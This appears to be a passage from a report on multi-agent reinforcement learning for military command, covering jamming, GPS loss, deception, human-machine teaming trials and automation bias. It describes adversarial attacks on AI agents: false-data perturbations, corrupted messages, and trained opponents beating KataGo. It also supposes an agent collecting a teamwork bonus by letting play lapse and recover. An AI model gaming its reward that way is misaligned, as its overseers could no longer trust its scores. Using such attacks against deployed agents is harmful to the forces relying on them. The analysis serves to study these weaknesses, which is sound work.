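| An enemy that learns | After watching two strikes, the batteries hold their fire until the aircraft turn for home | Intent |

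Training prepares agents much better for random failures than for deliberate interference. Suppose one plan for the strait relies on data links and wins 95% of simulated battles when they work, but 10% when they fail. A more cautious plan wins 80% either way. If the links fail at random in 5% of training battles, the first plan wins about 91% overall, and training will favour it unless the failure rate rises above about 18%. But an enemy who notices the plan's dependence on the links can jam them every time, reducing its win rate to 10%.

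Training with random noise looks for the policy π with the best average over the possible conditions u:

Σ p(u) J(π, u)

where J is the expected reward and p(u) is how often each condition occurs in the simulator. Against an opponent who chooses the condition, the number that matters is the lowest one:

min J(π, u), over every u the enemy can bring about

Adding noise to the simulator during training improves a policy's performance against hostile interference only if the noise includes the conditions an enemy would choose. Training for every imaginable condition doesn't work, because the resulting policy would be so cautious that it would rarely act. Real enemies have limits; a jammer, for instance, has limited power and reveals its position when it transmits. Designers therefore have to decide what the enemy can do, and the policy may fail against an enemy who can do more.

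The type of disturbance also matters. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic signals and power grids. They disturbed either the agents' observations or their actions, using random noise, interference chosen to do the most immediate harm, or interference from a trained opponent. They applied each disturbance both weakly to the whole team and strongly to one member, which made twelve tests. A thirteenth test changed physical properties such as mass.

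Robustness to one type of disturbance did not carry over to the others. A team that tolerated disturbed actions by all its members could still fail when a single member's observations were wrong. MAPPO coped better with bad observations, while MADDPG, an older method that adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training, coped better with disturbed actions. The teams that did best in clean conditions usually did best under mild disturbance too, but less reliably as the disturbance grew. A high win rate in an undisturbed simulator is therefore some evidence that a team can handle small faults, but much weaker evidence that it can withstand a determined attack.

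Li and colleagues also separate robustness, which is how well a team performs during a disturbance, from resilience, which is how well it recovers afterwards. They measured resilience by starting a new episode from the disordered position the disturbance had left the team in. For example, one drone group might scatter under jamming and re-form a minute later, while another might hold together under constant noise but never recover once scattered, because no training episode started from a scattered position. The military tests of sight, navigation and corrupted data described below continued the disturbance throughout the battle, so they measured only robustness.

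### A learned common operational picture

If no single unit sees enough, the units can pool what they see. *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogenous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sur, Raghavan and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute SRI and the US Army Research Laboratory, describes agents that learn to build a common operational picture by themselves, including what to put in the messages they exchange. This is difficult because each agent sees the world from its own position. If one drone sees a tank 1,200 metres away on a certain bearing, a teammate across the battlefield has to work out where the tank is relative to itself, which is hard when neither has GPS.

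At each step of the simulation, the agents do the following:

1. Each agent's encoder, a neural network, compresses what the agent sees and its last action into a short list of numbers.
2. The agent sends this list together with a second one, which summarises its current picture of the whole battlefield. The summary lets a report travel along a chain of agents without each of them forwarding every message it has received.
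3. The receiving agent's network weighs the incoming messages and merges them. A lost message arrives as zeros, and the sender doesn't find out.
4. The agents repeat the exchange, normally three times, so that their pictures can converge.
5. A network with a memory updates the agent's picture. If scouts have reported the enemy's starting positions, these can fill the memory at the outset.
6. A decoder turns the memory into estimates of every unit's position and health. The same memory feeds the agent's policy, which QMIX trains.

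During training, the algorithm compares the decoded picture with the simulator's true state and adjusts all the networks together. In operation there is no true state to compare with, but an officer could still run the decoder to see the picture the agents are acting on. With most learned communication, nobody can tell what the messages mean. Sur and colleagues did not try the system with human operators. They argue that an enemy could not easily interpret the messages, but this is weaker protection than encryption, because all the agents share the same networks and an enemy who captured a working drone might have the decoder.

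The tests used three StarCraft II scenarios. In the first, an aircraft has to find a single enemy unit and guide ten ground units to it, all of which must attack together. In the second, three fast friendly units fight five slower ones by hitting and withdrawing. The third is TigerClaw, the Army's riverbed crossing scenario. Three exchanges per step instead of one raised the win rate in the first scenario from 33% to 97%, but extra exchanges made little difference in the other two.

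Sur and colleagues report an error of less than 5% for the learned picture, but this applies only to positions, and the error in estimating health was about twice as large. The 5% is a mean squared error, so on a scale from 0 to 1 it would correspond to a typical miss of up to about 0.22, which is a large distance on the map. In one TigerClaw example, the picture showed friendly units in the right places but not the enemy units beyond visual range, which a commander most needs help locating.

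The picture also kept showing some dead units as alive for a few steps. In one case it displayed four Red units, two of which were already dead, and left out another that was alive. An extra training penalty for this mistake made it much rarer without lowering the win rate.

The display shows uncertainty by drawing an ellipse around each unit, and the ellipse shrinks as the agents' separate pictures agree. But agents that share networks and messages can all make the same mistake, so a small ellipse shows only that they agree. A decoy that fooled every agent would also get a small ellipse. This could produce Luzeaux's worst case, a command system that displays certainty where none exists, even with no fault in the software.

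### Shorter sight, no GPS and new starting positions

The researchers tested each policy in 5,000 battles against a Red force that followed fixed rules. In TigerClaw, the agents had trained with a sight range of 30 pixels, which the researchers then reduced.

| Win rate in TigerClaw | 30 pixels | 20 pixels | 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX without communication | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| QMIX, agents share raw observations | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
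| QMIX with the learned picture | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Communication clearly helped when sight was short. Agents using the learned picture did better than agents sharing raw observations at 20 pixels but not at 10, so at the shortest range the benefit seems to come from communication itself. The learned picture had a larger advantage in the three-against-five scenario. When sight fell from nine pixels to six, agents using it still won 94% of battles, compared with 79% for plain QMIX and 11% for agents sharing raw observations. At three pixels, every version lost every battle.

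In these tests the agents saw less but could still exchange messages. Sur and colleagues describe the fog as a form of denied communication, but they report no separate win rates for lost messages and did not vary the bandwidth. An enemy able to blind the sensors would probably attack the radios too. Agents that had learned to rely on messages might then do worse than agents trained without them.

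The GPS test compared policies that lost GPS after training with policies that had trained without it.

| Win rate with the learned picture | GPS for all | GPS for some | No GPS | No GPS, trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and ten ground units | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Three against five | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| TigerClaw | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The last column helps show whether agents did worse because they lacked information or because they had not practised without it. In the aircraft scenario, performance fell by 29 percentage points without GPS, and training without it recovered 26 of them. The agents could navigate by other means but had never needed to. In TigerClaw, training without GPS recovered the whole loss. In the three-against-five scenario it recovered nothing, so either the missing positions were indispensable there or this training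 method could not find a substitute. These results suggest that a force that expects jamming should train its agents under jamming, though that does not always help.

Sur and colleagues conclude that even one agent with GPS can reduce the damage in all three scenarios, but their figures support this in only two. In the aircraft scenario, the result was 68% both when the aircraft kept its GPS and when no agent had GPS. They also don't report GPS results for plain QMIX, so the test doesn't show how much the learned picture contributed.

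Changed laydowns produced the study's clearest failure. The averages below cover only starting positions on which the agents had not trained.

| Average win rate on new laydowns | Three against five | Aircraft and ten ground units | TigerClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX without communication | 84.3% | 38.0% | 78.5% |
| QMIX, agents share raw observations | 86.3% | 59.0% | 80.0% |
| QMIX with the learned picture | 69.7% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

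Agents using the learned picture did best in two scenarios and worst in the third, where they won only 54% of battles on one laydown. Plain QMIX, which has no communication, won 75% on the same laydown. This is possibly because the picture became less accurate late in training, while the policy was still improving, so the agents may have come to depend on inaccurate information. Even correct information could hurt performance on a new laydown. When QMIX agents without communication received the true starting positions as an extra input, they won every battle on the training laydown but only 11% on one of the new ones, where plain QMIX won 87%. They had probably learned a routine that fitted one particular set of positions.

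Across all eight new laydowns, agents using the learned picture won 79% of battles and those using raw sharing won 75%. The published win rates are 84% for the learned picture and 65% for the best rival method of learned communication. These figures overstate the advantage because they include the laydowns used in training and leave out raw sharing.

The agents received no information about terrain, and their mission stayed the same, so these tests do not show how the agents would handle a changed map or a new order. The number of units was also fixed in advance. This restriction is common, and it can leave a policy unable to run at all when the number changes. Many standard networks have one output for each enemy they might attack, so a network trained against eight enemies cannot choose a ninth as a target. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026), MAPPO and QMIX won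 every battle in the StarCraft scenario they trained on but could not run on a larger one with more enemies. The paper's own method could run on the larger scenario without retraining, though it did somewhat worse than the standard methods on the original one.

### False data

An enemy who broke into a headquarters' network could change the data an agent receives. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, by researchers at Purdue University and the Army Research Laboratory, tested such attacks on agents that each commanded all five groups of Blue units. Blue attacked in the TigerClaw scenario and defended Fort Irwin in a scenario on the National Training Center map. In most cases, small changes to the data, meant to escape human notice, sharply reduced the agent's reward.

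In TigerClaw, the aviation Blue needs to win ended the battle with 2% of its health, while Red's kept 77%. Some Blue units moved back and forth around one spot, and others advanced on areas with no Red units. At Fort Irwin, Blue retreated to the bottom of the map and largely missed the battle. Its casualties rose only slightly, so an officer watching the losses might not have noticed anything wrong.

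An agent that the researchers had stopped training early withstood the attack better than a fully trained one, and so did a weak agent trained with another algorithm. Their choices hardly changed when the incoming data changed. That protects an agent against false data, but it also means the agent makes little use of true data. Robustness to false data is therefore of little value unless the agent also performs well in ordinary conditions.

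The study assumes that the attacker can alter the incoming data and knows the agent's network in full. This is a strong assumption for a system inside a guarded headquarters, but it is more plausible for drones, because one that comes down behind enemy lines may have its policy on board. The study shows how much damage such an attacker could do, but not how much an attacker with less knowledge could do. Attackers can also target messages between agents. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) reports that corrupted messages to a single agent can expose weaknesses even in communication methods designed to be robust.

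### Deception

An army can deceive an opponent without access to anyone's network. It can light fires in an empty camp, or fire at one crossing and attack at another. The opponent's sensors will report these actions correctly, and any error is in what the opponent infers from them.

Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director’s Future Ventures (FY21)*, described deception as an unsolved problem for learning agents. Their Army project built a simple board game with stacked boards for land and air, and sketched scenarios that future agents would have to handle. In one, a wall has two gaps. Friendly soldiers fire missiles through the left gap so that the enemy expects an attack there, and friendly tanks then go through the right one. To plan this, an agent needs some model of what the enemy will conclude from the missiles. In a second version, a cyber attack also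 adds decoy tanks to the enemy's picture near the left gap, so that the missile fire and the decoys seem to confirm each other.

The second version matters for multi-domain operations because their sensor networks are meant to increase confidence by combining sources. Suppose missile fire through the left gap is four times as likely before a real attack there as it is otherwise, and a radar track of tanks is five times as likely. A defender who starts from even odds and treats the reports as independent will put the odds of an attack from the left at 20 to 1, or about 95%. If the enemy staged both, the reports are worthless as evidence, and the defender has moved the reserves to the wrong side. Training with noisier radar wouldn't have prevented this, because simulator noise isn't designed to make the radar track match the missile fire.

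The report is more useful as a list of problems than as evidence about agents. Hung and colleagues had five people play 20 games in pairs and built simple agents that copied how often the players had chosen each action. These agents won between 77% and 89% of their games, but against opponents that moved at random. The study did not test whether an agent could deceive an opponent or detect deception, and later military studies have not done so either. When the Red force follows fixed rules, as in TigerClaw, it is not rewarded for deception, so agents that train against it have no incentive to question their observations.

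### What happened to superhuman Go programs

Making an agent stronger may not make it harder to fool, and the best evidence for this comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program that had learned through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games at settings where KataGo is superhuman.

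Amateurs could beat the opponent, but it had learned to steer KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged. It typically let KataGo form a ring of connected stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save them. Human experts learned the trick and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attack used only legal moves on a fully visible board and needed no false data.

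The result is consistent with the guarantee that comes with an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game, because self-play only approximates such a strategy. During self-play, KataGo faced only copies of itself, which were unlikely to try the positions it misjudged. A high win rate against such opponents is therefore a poor predictor of results against an opponent who is looking for mistakes.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a strong program on a different type of neural network. They trained new attackers against each defence. These attackers could run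 the defending program's network on any position but could not look inside it.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Win rate of a newly trained attacker | Attacker's computing as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, late 2023 version | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
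| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% | – |

The defences worked well against known attacks. The program trained on known positions never lost to the original attacker, and the nine-round program beat all earlier attackers nearly every time. But each new attacker found another way to win, and most of these attacks were variations on the same ring of stones, which a human beginner can learn to avoid. Defending against a fixed attack took little computing. Finding attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing as the defence over the nine rounds.

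Examining more positions per move helped the defender to some extent. The attacker that won 81% of games when the nine-round program examined 512 positions per move won 4% when the program examined 4,096. Other attackers still won often when the defender searched much further, as the table shows. Longer searches are more practical for a planning aid, which can run for minutes, than for a controller that has to act several times a second.

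An enemy might not be able to do the same in war. The Go attackers practised for an enormous number of games against an unchanging copy of their target and could see the whole board. A headquarters that keeps its software secret and updates it often would be harder to attack. However, the original attack also worked on programs it had not trained against, although it won only 2.5% of games against the new type of network until the researchers adapted the attack. An enemy could also practise on a captured drone or a copy built from observation. The risk seems greatest for a controller that runs unchanged on thousands of drones, because the enemy meets it every day and a trick that works on one drone will probably work on the rest.

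Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should favour the defender. Go programs are extremely strong, the attacker has few legal moves, and playing well doesn't conflict with playing safely. The researchers expect open-ended real-world tasks to be harder to secure. A military simulator has far more possible actions than a Go board, as well as hidden information and often a flawed scoring rule. None of the military agents covered here dominates its game as KataGo dominates Go.

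### Robust training and its price

Researchers have tried to build predictable disruptions into training. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains StarCraft teams against interference that disrupts one unit and then the teammates that come to its aid. In one illustrated battle, an ordinary QMIX team collapsed under this interference. The team trained against it moved its unaffected units in front of the disrupted one, concentrated fire on that unit's attackers, and won. More of its units survived than when an ordinary team fought without interference, so the training had no visible drawback in this case, though one battle is not much evidence.

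Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cope with attacks on their coordination. The training repeatedly split the team into two groups and disrupted interactions between them, so that the agents learned to act when they could not see part of the team or coordinate with it. The resulting teams did better than those trained with earlier robust methods against a range of attacks, and also when some members were missing, which makes the approach relevant to a force that expects losses.

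Lee and colleagues also prove that a team under attack faces an ordinary Dec-POMDP with altered rules, so standard training methods still apply. But they assume a fixed attacker. If the attacker retrains after the team has finished training, the rules change again, and the team is in the same position as the defended Go programs.

Another approach is to define a set of possible worlds and prepare for the worst of them. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, show that the agents can't do this separately. If a strike aircraft prepares for the radar that would hurt it most while a frigate prepares for a different enemy, their cautious choices may conflict. All the agents have to prepare for the case that is worst for the team. The method then works with VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, and its estimate of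 the team's results is never too optimistic as long as the real world lies inside the assumed set. The proof also assumes that the agents' combined observations reveal the full state, so it doesn't cover an enemy that no agent has spotted.

The robust training method was tested on the three-against-five StarCraft scenario, with random errors added to the enemy positions that the agents saw. Training with a little caution clearly raised the win rate above that of ordinary training. As training guarded against a wider range of possible conditions, the gain shrank and then became a loss because the agents were too careful. The errors were random, so the test doesn't show how the team would perform against an enemy that chose them. In separate tests on heating and cooling buildings, robust training did not always reduce performance in the original conditions, and in several cases improved it.

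The StarCraft version has a less obvious cost for multi-domain missions. It assumes that at every step there is a probability ρ of landing in the worst possible situation, from which no further reward can come. Instead of the usual r + γV, where V is the expected value of what follows, it values an action at

r + γ(1 − ρ)V

which is the same calculation with a smaller discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and ρ at 0.05, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 5% of its value instead of 60%. Caution of this kind makes the agents short-sighted. That may be harmless in a brief skirmish, but a ship with a two-day passage ahead would lose practically all incentive to sail, even if ρ were only one in ten thousand per second. Designers could set the risk per voyage instead of per second, but they would then have to estimate it separately for each kind of action in each domain.

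Tuning the training settings may be a simpler first step. Li and colleagues raised ordinary performance by an average of 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% just by choosing better settings for each task. They chose the settings using the same measures they then reported, which probably overstates the gains, but similar settings also helped an existing robust training method. Sharing one policy network among all agents often made teams less robust, which is another reason to avoid it in a mixed force, though it remained useful for identical agents.

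## Experiments with human operators and agent teams

Training can prepare agents only for disruptions someone has anticipated, so most proposals rely on people to catch the remaining failures. How well people do this depends on their share of the work, the time they have and their ability to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Most military experiments with human participants have used language models or software of undisclosed design rather than MARL, so they provide more evidence about how staffs handle machine advice than about learning agents.

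### Dividing the work

In the simplest arrangement, agents propose several courses of action (COAs) and a person chooses one. Most of that person's time goes into reading. If agents offer a commander five COAs for reopening a strait and each needs ten minutes, reading them takes 50 minutes, however quickly the software produced them. The commander also has to notice what is missing from the list, which is harder than comparing the options on it.

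A person can instead set goals and limits in advance and let the agents act within them. A commander might send six drones to search the northern shore, forbid them to cross a certain line and require permission for any attack. The commander does the careful thinking early and then mostly waits for exceptions. But exceptions tend to arise when something is already going wrong, and the commander first has to work out what the drones have been doing. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated approval requests burden people, and that passing a decision to a person achieves little if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it.

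People and agents can also work as teammates, without anyone approving each move. A pilot with two uncrewed escorts, for example, has to fly the aircraft while predicting what the escorts will do, and the escorts' policies have to cope with whatever the pilot does. The pilot makes few formal decisions about the escorts but has to pay continuous attention to them.

One system can combine all of these arrangements, because authority over gathering information can be separate from authority over the attack. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly from the US Army Research Laboratory, warn that AI-generated plans could reduce commanders to supervising output they don't understand and can't usefully change. Commanders would still choose, but their choices would have little effect, which is why the legal debate is about whether human control is meaningful.

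### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run a series of events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) to test software that proposes options. Each two-week event in Las Vegas brings software companies together with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to tasks. The companies write or adapt their tools during the event, and the battle managers try them in simulated combat. Each of the 2025 events covered one narrow function, and a follow-up called MASH chained three.

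| Event | What the software did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Listed permissible actions towards a target or other object | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | Recommendations 16 times faster, 30 times as many |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generated courses of action | Under a minute, against 19 minutes for people; best tool 97% valid, people 48% |
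| MASH, May 2026 | Combined all three functions | One participant's team finished five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that in the first event, American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then faced similar scenarios with the new software. They had therefore had some practice before they used the software. Henley mentions no comparison group that repeated the task unaided, so the effect of practice is unknown. Practice probably doesn't explain a sevenfold gain in speed, but it could affect the finding that the software made about as many errors as people did.

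Press coverage also described the result imprecisely. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that the tools doubled the number of problems that people could address. The colonel in charge had said only that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working alone did. The two claims differ because a response from the software helps only if somebody has time to use it.

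That difference became larger in DASH 2. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. A battle manager would need more than eight hours to look at every solution from one tool for five seconds each. The operators depended on the software's ranking, so the ranking rule determined which options they were likely to consider. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and the Air Force said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

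The speed figures for DASH 2 also seem to measure different things. The US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* says the software took under ten seconds. If that was 16 times faster than people, people took less than three minutes. But a participant quoted in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* recalled that the process took about ten minutes without the software. The 16-fold gain may therefore refer to producing a recommendation, while the ten minutes may also include understanding the task and deciding.

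DASH 3 produced the most striking comparison, but also the one that needs the most careful interpretation. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* compares the best tool with typical human performance. The other tools' scores are missing, so readers can't tell whether 97% was typical of the software. The number of operators is also missing. A headquarters would need to know how often a person choosing from the software's list would end up with a valid plan, but the figures only compare software working alone with people working alone.

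The conditions also favoured the software. Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems came from several domains and included protecting a drifting warship. Participants had about 20 pages of unfamiliar material to absorb and an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports these caveats from the colonel who ran the event. He added that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating COAs is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

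Although the conditions favoured the software, they were also partly realistic. Staffs in multi-domain operations will often face unfamiliar weapons and too much to read, and software that retains the whole briefing has an advantage there. One battle manager, initially a sceptic, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Whether such output helps depends on how long staff take to find and fix its flaws.

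MASH moved closer to a real workflow because one company's tool used the output of another's. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but finished five or six with the tool. Officials were still analysing the data and gave no error rates, which matter more once tools are linked. If three tools are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right only 73% of the time, unless an operator catches mistakes between the steps.

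The Air Force has not published the methods behind the individual tools. Its accounts mention software agents and the risk of false output from language models, but not MARL. Some tools may use conventional optimisation. DASH is evidence that software can speed up narrow staff tasks in a simulation, but not evidence for any of the training methods in the StarCraft experiments.

### Wargames at the Army's colleges

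On 12 November 2025, students at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, played a wargame with a language model as umpire. The 32 officers, in two groups, commanded a joint task force trying to restore access to the sea in the Indo-Pacific. According to Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration in professional*, students and instructors built the one-day game.

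*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal, describes the procedure. Officers entered each unit's task, purpose and map square in a spreadsheet. The model's input also included the scenario, doctrine and tables of missile hit probabilities. It returned 800 to 1,200 words on the outcome, including losses, fuel stocks and new intelligence. The officers checked the result, corrected it if necessary and began the next turn.

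The two groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand completed one or two each. The article calls this a fivefold increase, but nine is the combined total. Each group averaged 4.5 turns, about 2 to 4.5 times as many as a manual team, assuming that the manual teams were the same size as one group. The article also argues that hundreds of random trials within each turn made the nine turns equivalent to 900. Repeated trials can show how much luck affects the result of a decision, but they don't let players make new decisions as extra turns do.

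The model detected a fuel shortage at a staging base before the supply officers did. The AI-assisted officers also identified 40% more risks and possible changes of plan than the manual groups. If they also played at least twice as many turns, they found fewer per turn. They may have been running out of new ones to find, or the faster pace may have left less time to look.

The officers repeatedly had to correct the model acting as umpire. It underestimated the density of enemy missile salvos, so they made the enemy more lethal. They also had to restate the situation when the model reached its input limit. Each checking session lasted 60 to 90 seconds. Just reading the model's report takes three to five minutes at 250 words a minute, so the officers must have divided it up, read it earlier or skimmed it. The article describes errors they caught, but nobody compared the model's rulings with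 an independent umpire's, so the number they missed is unknown.

Army colleges have also used language models to help run exercises and games. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes one acting as the senior headquarters in a student exercise, and War Room (2026) reports that some Army War College seminars used them to speed up rulings in tabletop games. These uses are sensible and low-risk, because students can learn from discussing a bad ruling.

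A game at the War College in July 2025 showed that bad advice from an AI tool can persist. The players used Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers had at first discouraged its use because of earlier experience. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked for a solution, and the tool produced a plausible plan that ignored limits on resources. About 30 minutes into play, the players recognised the flaw, but one still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

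Two biases were probably at work. Anchoring is the tendency to favor the first plan people see, and a confident colonel's sketch could have caused it too. Automation bias is deference to a machine despite contrary evidence, and it fits the player's remark better. Because no team received the same flawed plan from a person, it is impossible to separate the two effects in this game. Wilcox and Metcalf fairly call their evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that letting people think first is not enough if they drop their own ideas when the tool becomes available.

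Their other example is weaker. The tool didn't raise Taiwan in an exercise about a Chinese cyber attack, and Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such tools can't reason about unprecedented situations. But the scenario never mentioned Taiwan, and the students didn't raise it either. The students' final proposal was also much less aggressive than the tool's first recommendation, so they did not simply defer to it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its blind spots are weak evidence about newer models. People's habit of relying on an early, confident answer may last longer than those blind spots.

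### Partners who have never trained together

Agents trained only with one another can work well together but poorly with people, because self-play rewards any convention that works, even an arbitrary one. For example, two drones approaching head-on might learn that each should turn right. Turning left would have worked equally well, but the trained policy is not prepared for a partner that does so. A human pilot who turned left would then fly into the drone's path. The drone's training score would not reveal this problem, because its training partner always followed the same convention.

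Larger tasks involve many such conventions, including who goes first, who waits and what a pause means. Researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for working well with new partners without further training. The usual way to achieve this is to train an agent with a large pool of varied simulated partners. However, an agent that has to work with every kind of partner may settle on safe, unhelpful behaviour, and the pool may still not include a partner that acts like a person.

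Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, tested a method that also steers partners towards better teamwork. The setting was Overcooked, a cooking game in which players share a kitchen and a score, and everything rests on MARL. Training has three stages:

1. The algorithm trains a pool of teams. Agents earn extra reward for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely, and for behaving differently from other teams in the pool.
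2. A second network learns to recognise which team in the pool the current play most resembles.
3. The final agent earns a bonus when play becomes more like that of the pool's stronger teams.

The network's estimate of the quality of play is

Q(h) = Σ p(m) S(m)

where p(m) is the estimated resemblance of the recent history h to team m, and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the pool has a good team that scores 0.9 and a poor one that scores 0.3. If play resembles them in proportions of 20% and 80%, Q is 0.42. If the proportions shift to 70% and 30%, Q rises to 0.72 and the agent earns 0.30, multiplied by a chosen weight. The agent loses nothing when Q falls. In principle it could collect the bonus repeatedly by letting teamwork lapse and recover, much like a squad that earns points for approaching the enemy by pacing back and forth, though there is no sign that this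 happened.

Thirty people took part. Ten played alone with an agent, and the other 20 formed ten pairs, each joined by one agent. Everyone played three kitchens with each of three agents, one trained by the new method and two by older methods that rely on varied partners. The clearest results were these:

| Team and kitchen | New method | Older methods |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one agent; long chain of steps | 251.4 | 217.0 and 173.7 |
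| Two people, one agent; players depend on one another for supplies | 479.1 | 435.1 and 423.0 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The design allowed 12 such comparisons, and the researchers corrected for multiple tests only within each kitchen, so the method helped in some settings rather than in general. They also didn't test ordinary self-play agents with people, so the study can't show how much worse those agents would have done. In one simulated three-agent kitchen, a simple hand-written rule beat all the learned agents.

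The game advanced only after every player had chosen a move, so a slow human partner did not put the team at a disadvantage, as one could in combat. The players could not talk, which made coordination harder. Despite the better scores, people trusted the agents less than they trusted their human teammates.

In a military team, an allied drone, a replacement aircraft or a newer version of the same policy may follow different conventions, just as a human partner may. Training with varied partners would probably help in all these cases, but agents and their operators would still need time to practise together.

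### Learning from human guidance

People can also shape the agents during training. The simplest way is demonstration, in which the agent learns from examples of what a person did, as in the TigerClaw curriculum. Demonstrations are easy to give, but they cover only the situations the person encountered, and the agent can copy habits that did not affect the result.

With preferences, a person compares two plans and says which is better. A common method assumes that each plan has a hidden value R and that the person chooses plan A over plan B with probability

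1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If two plans have the same estimated reward, the predicted chance that the person chooses either one is 50%, and if one plan's reward is higher by 2, the chance that they choose it is 88%. Training adjusts the estimated reward until it predicts the person's choices, and the agent then learns from that estimate. This helps when an officer can recognise a good plan but can't write a scoring rule for it.

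Each comparison gives little information, though. In the TigerClaw tests, one agent destroyed about 15 Red units and lost 13.6 Blue ones, while another destroyed 13.2 and lost 2.9. Suppose an officer values a plan at its kills minus w times its losses. Preferring the second result shows only that w is greater than 0.17, meaning that a Blue unit is worth more than about a sixth of a Red one, which few commanders would have doubted. The software has to find closer comparisons, and at 30 seconds each an officer could make at most 960 in an eight-hour day. TigerClaw's agents trained for 112,000 battles, so the learned reward would have to score nearly all of them without an officer's input.

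Corrections are more specific. For example, an officer might stop a drone that is about to cross a boundary and show it a different route. It is difficult to tell from the correction whether the boundary always applies or applies only today because of friendly artillery. With several agents, correcting one also changes the situation the others face. If the officer only marks the whole team's plan as bad, the algorithm has the credit assignment problem again, because the mark doesn't identify which agent caused the trouble.

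Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, make the Army's case for developing these methods. They argue that staffs could revise courses of action quickly by interacting with the software, that scattered command posts could better predict one another's actions when communications fail, and that the software could retain expertise when officers move to new posts. But the software might also retain the preferences of a commander who has left, and the successor may not know they are there.

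The paper is a research agenda that lists many open problems and reports no experiment. Most methods learn from one person or treat several people as one. A headquarters has specialists who disagree, and averaging their feedback could obscure feedback from the only officer who knows that the port is mined. An army has many levels of command, but existing hierarchical methods usually have two and take feedback at only one. Few methods let people guide a group of interacting agents throughout training.

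Staffs may prefer to give guidance in words, as people did with the language-model planner in TigerClaw. Their comments changed the current plan without any retraining, but the model retained nothing from them for the next battle.

### Explaining a team's behaviour

An officer who has to approve a plan needs some explanation of why the agents chose it. In Army practice, human subordinates provide this by restating the mission and the commander's intent in a confirmation briefing, then explaining in a back briefing how they will carry out their part. Madison, McDowell and colleagues treat both as ways commanders exercise control today. A trained policy can't give either briefing, and it reflects the commander's intent only as far as the reward function captured it.

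Explaining each agent separately isn't enough for a team. In the earlier example, two aircraft gain 8 if both attack and lose 12 if only one does, and QMIX training taught each to hold back. An explanation based on the jammer's own scores would be that holding scored higher than attacking. That would describe the policy accurately, but it wouldn't show that the team would have done much better if both aircraft had attacked.

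A more useful explanation would include the dependence between the aircraft, for example that the jammer should attack only if the chance of the strike aircraft attacking is above 3/8. An officer can check that, perhaps by calling the crew. Designers can also make parts of a policy readable, for example with macro-actions or a learned common operational picture. But a readable picture shows only what information the policy had, not how the policy used it.

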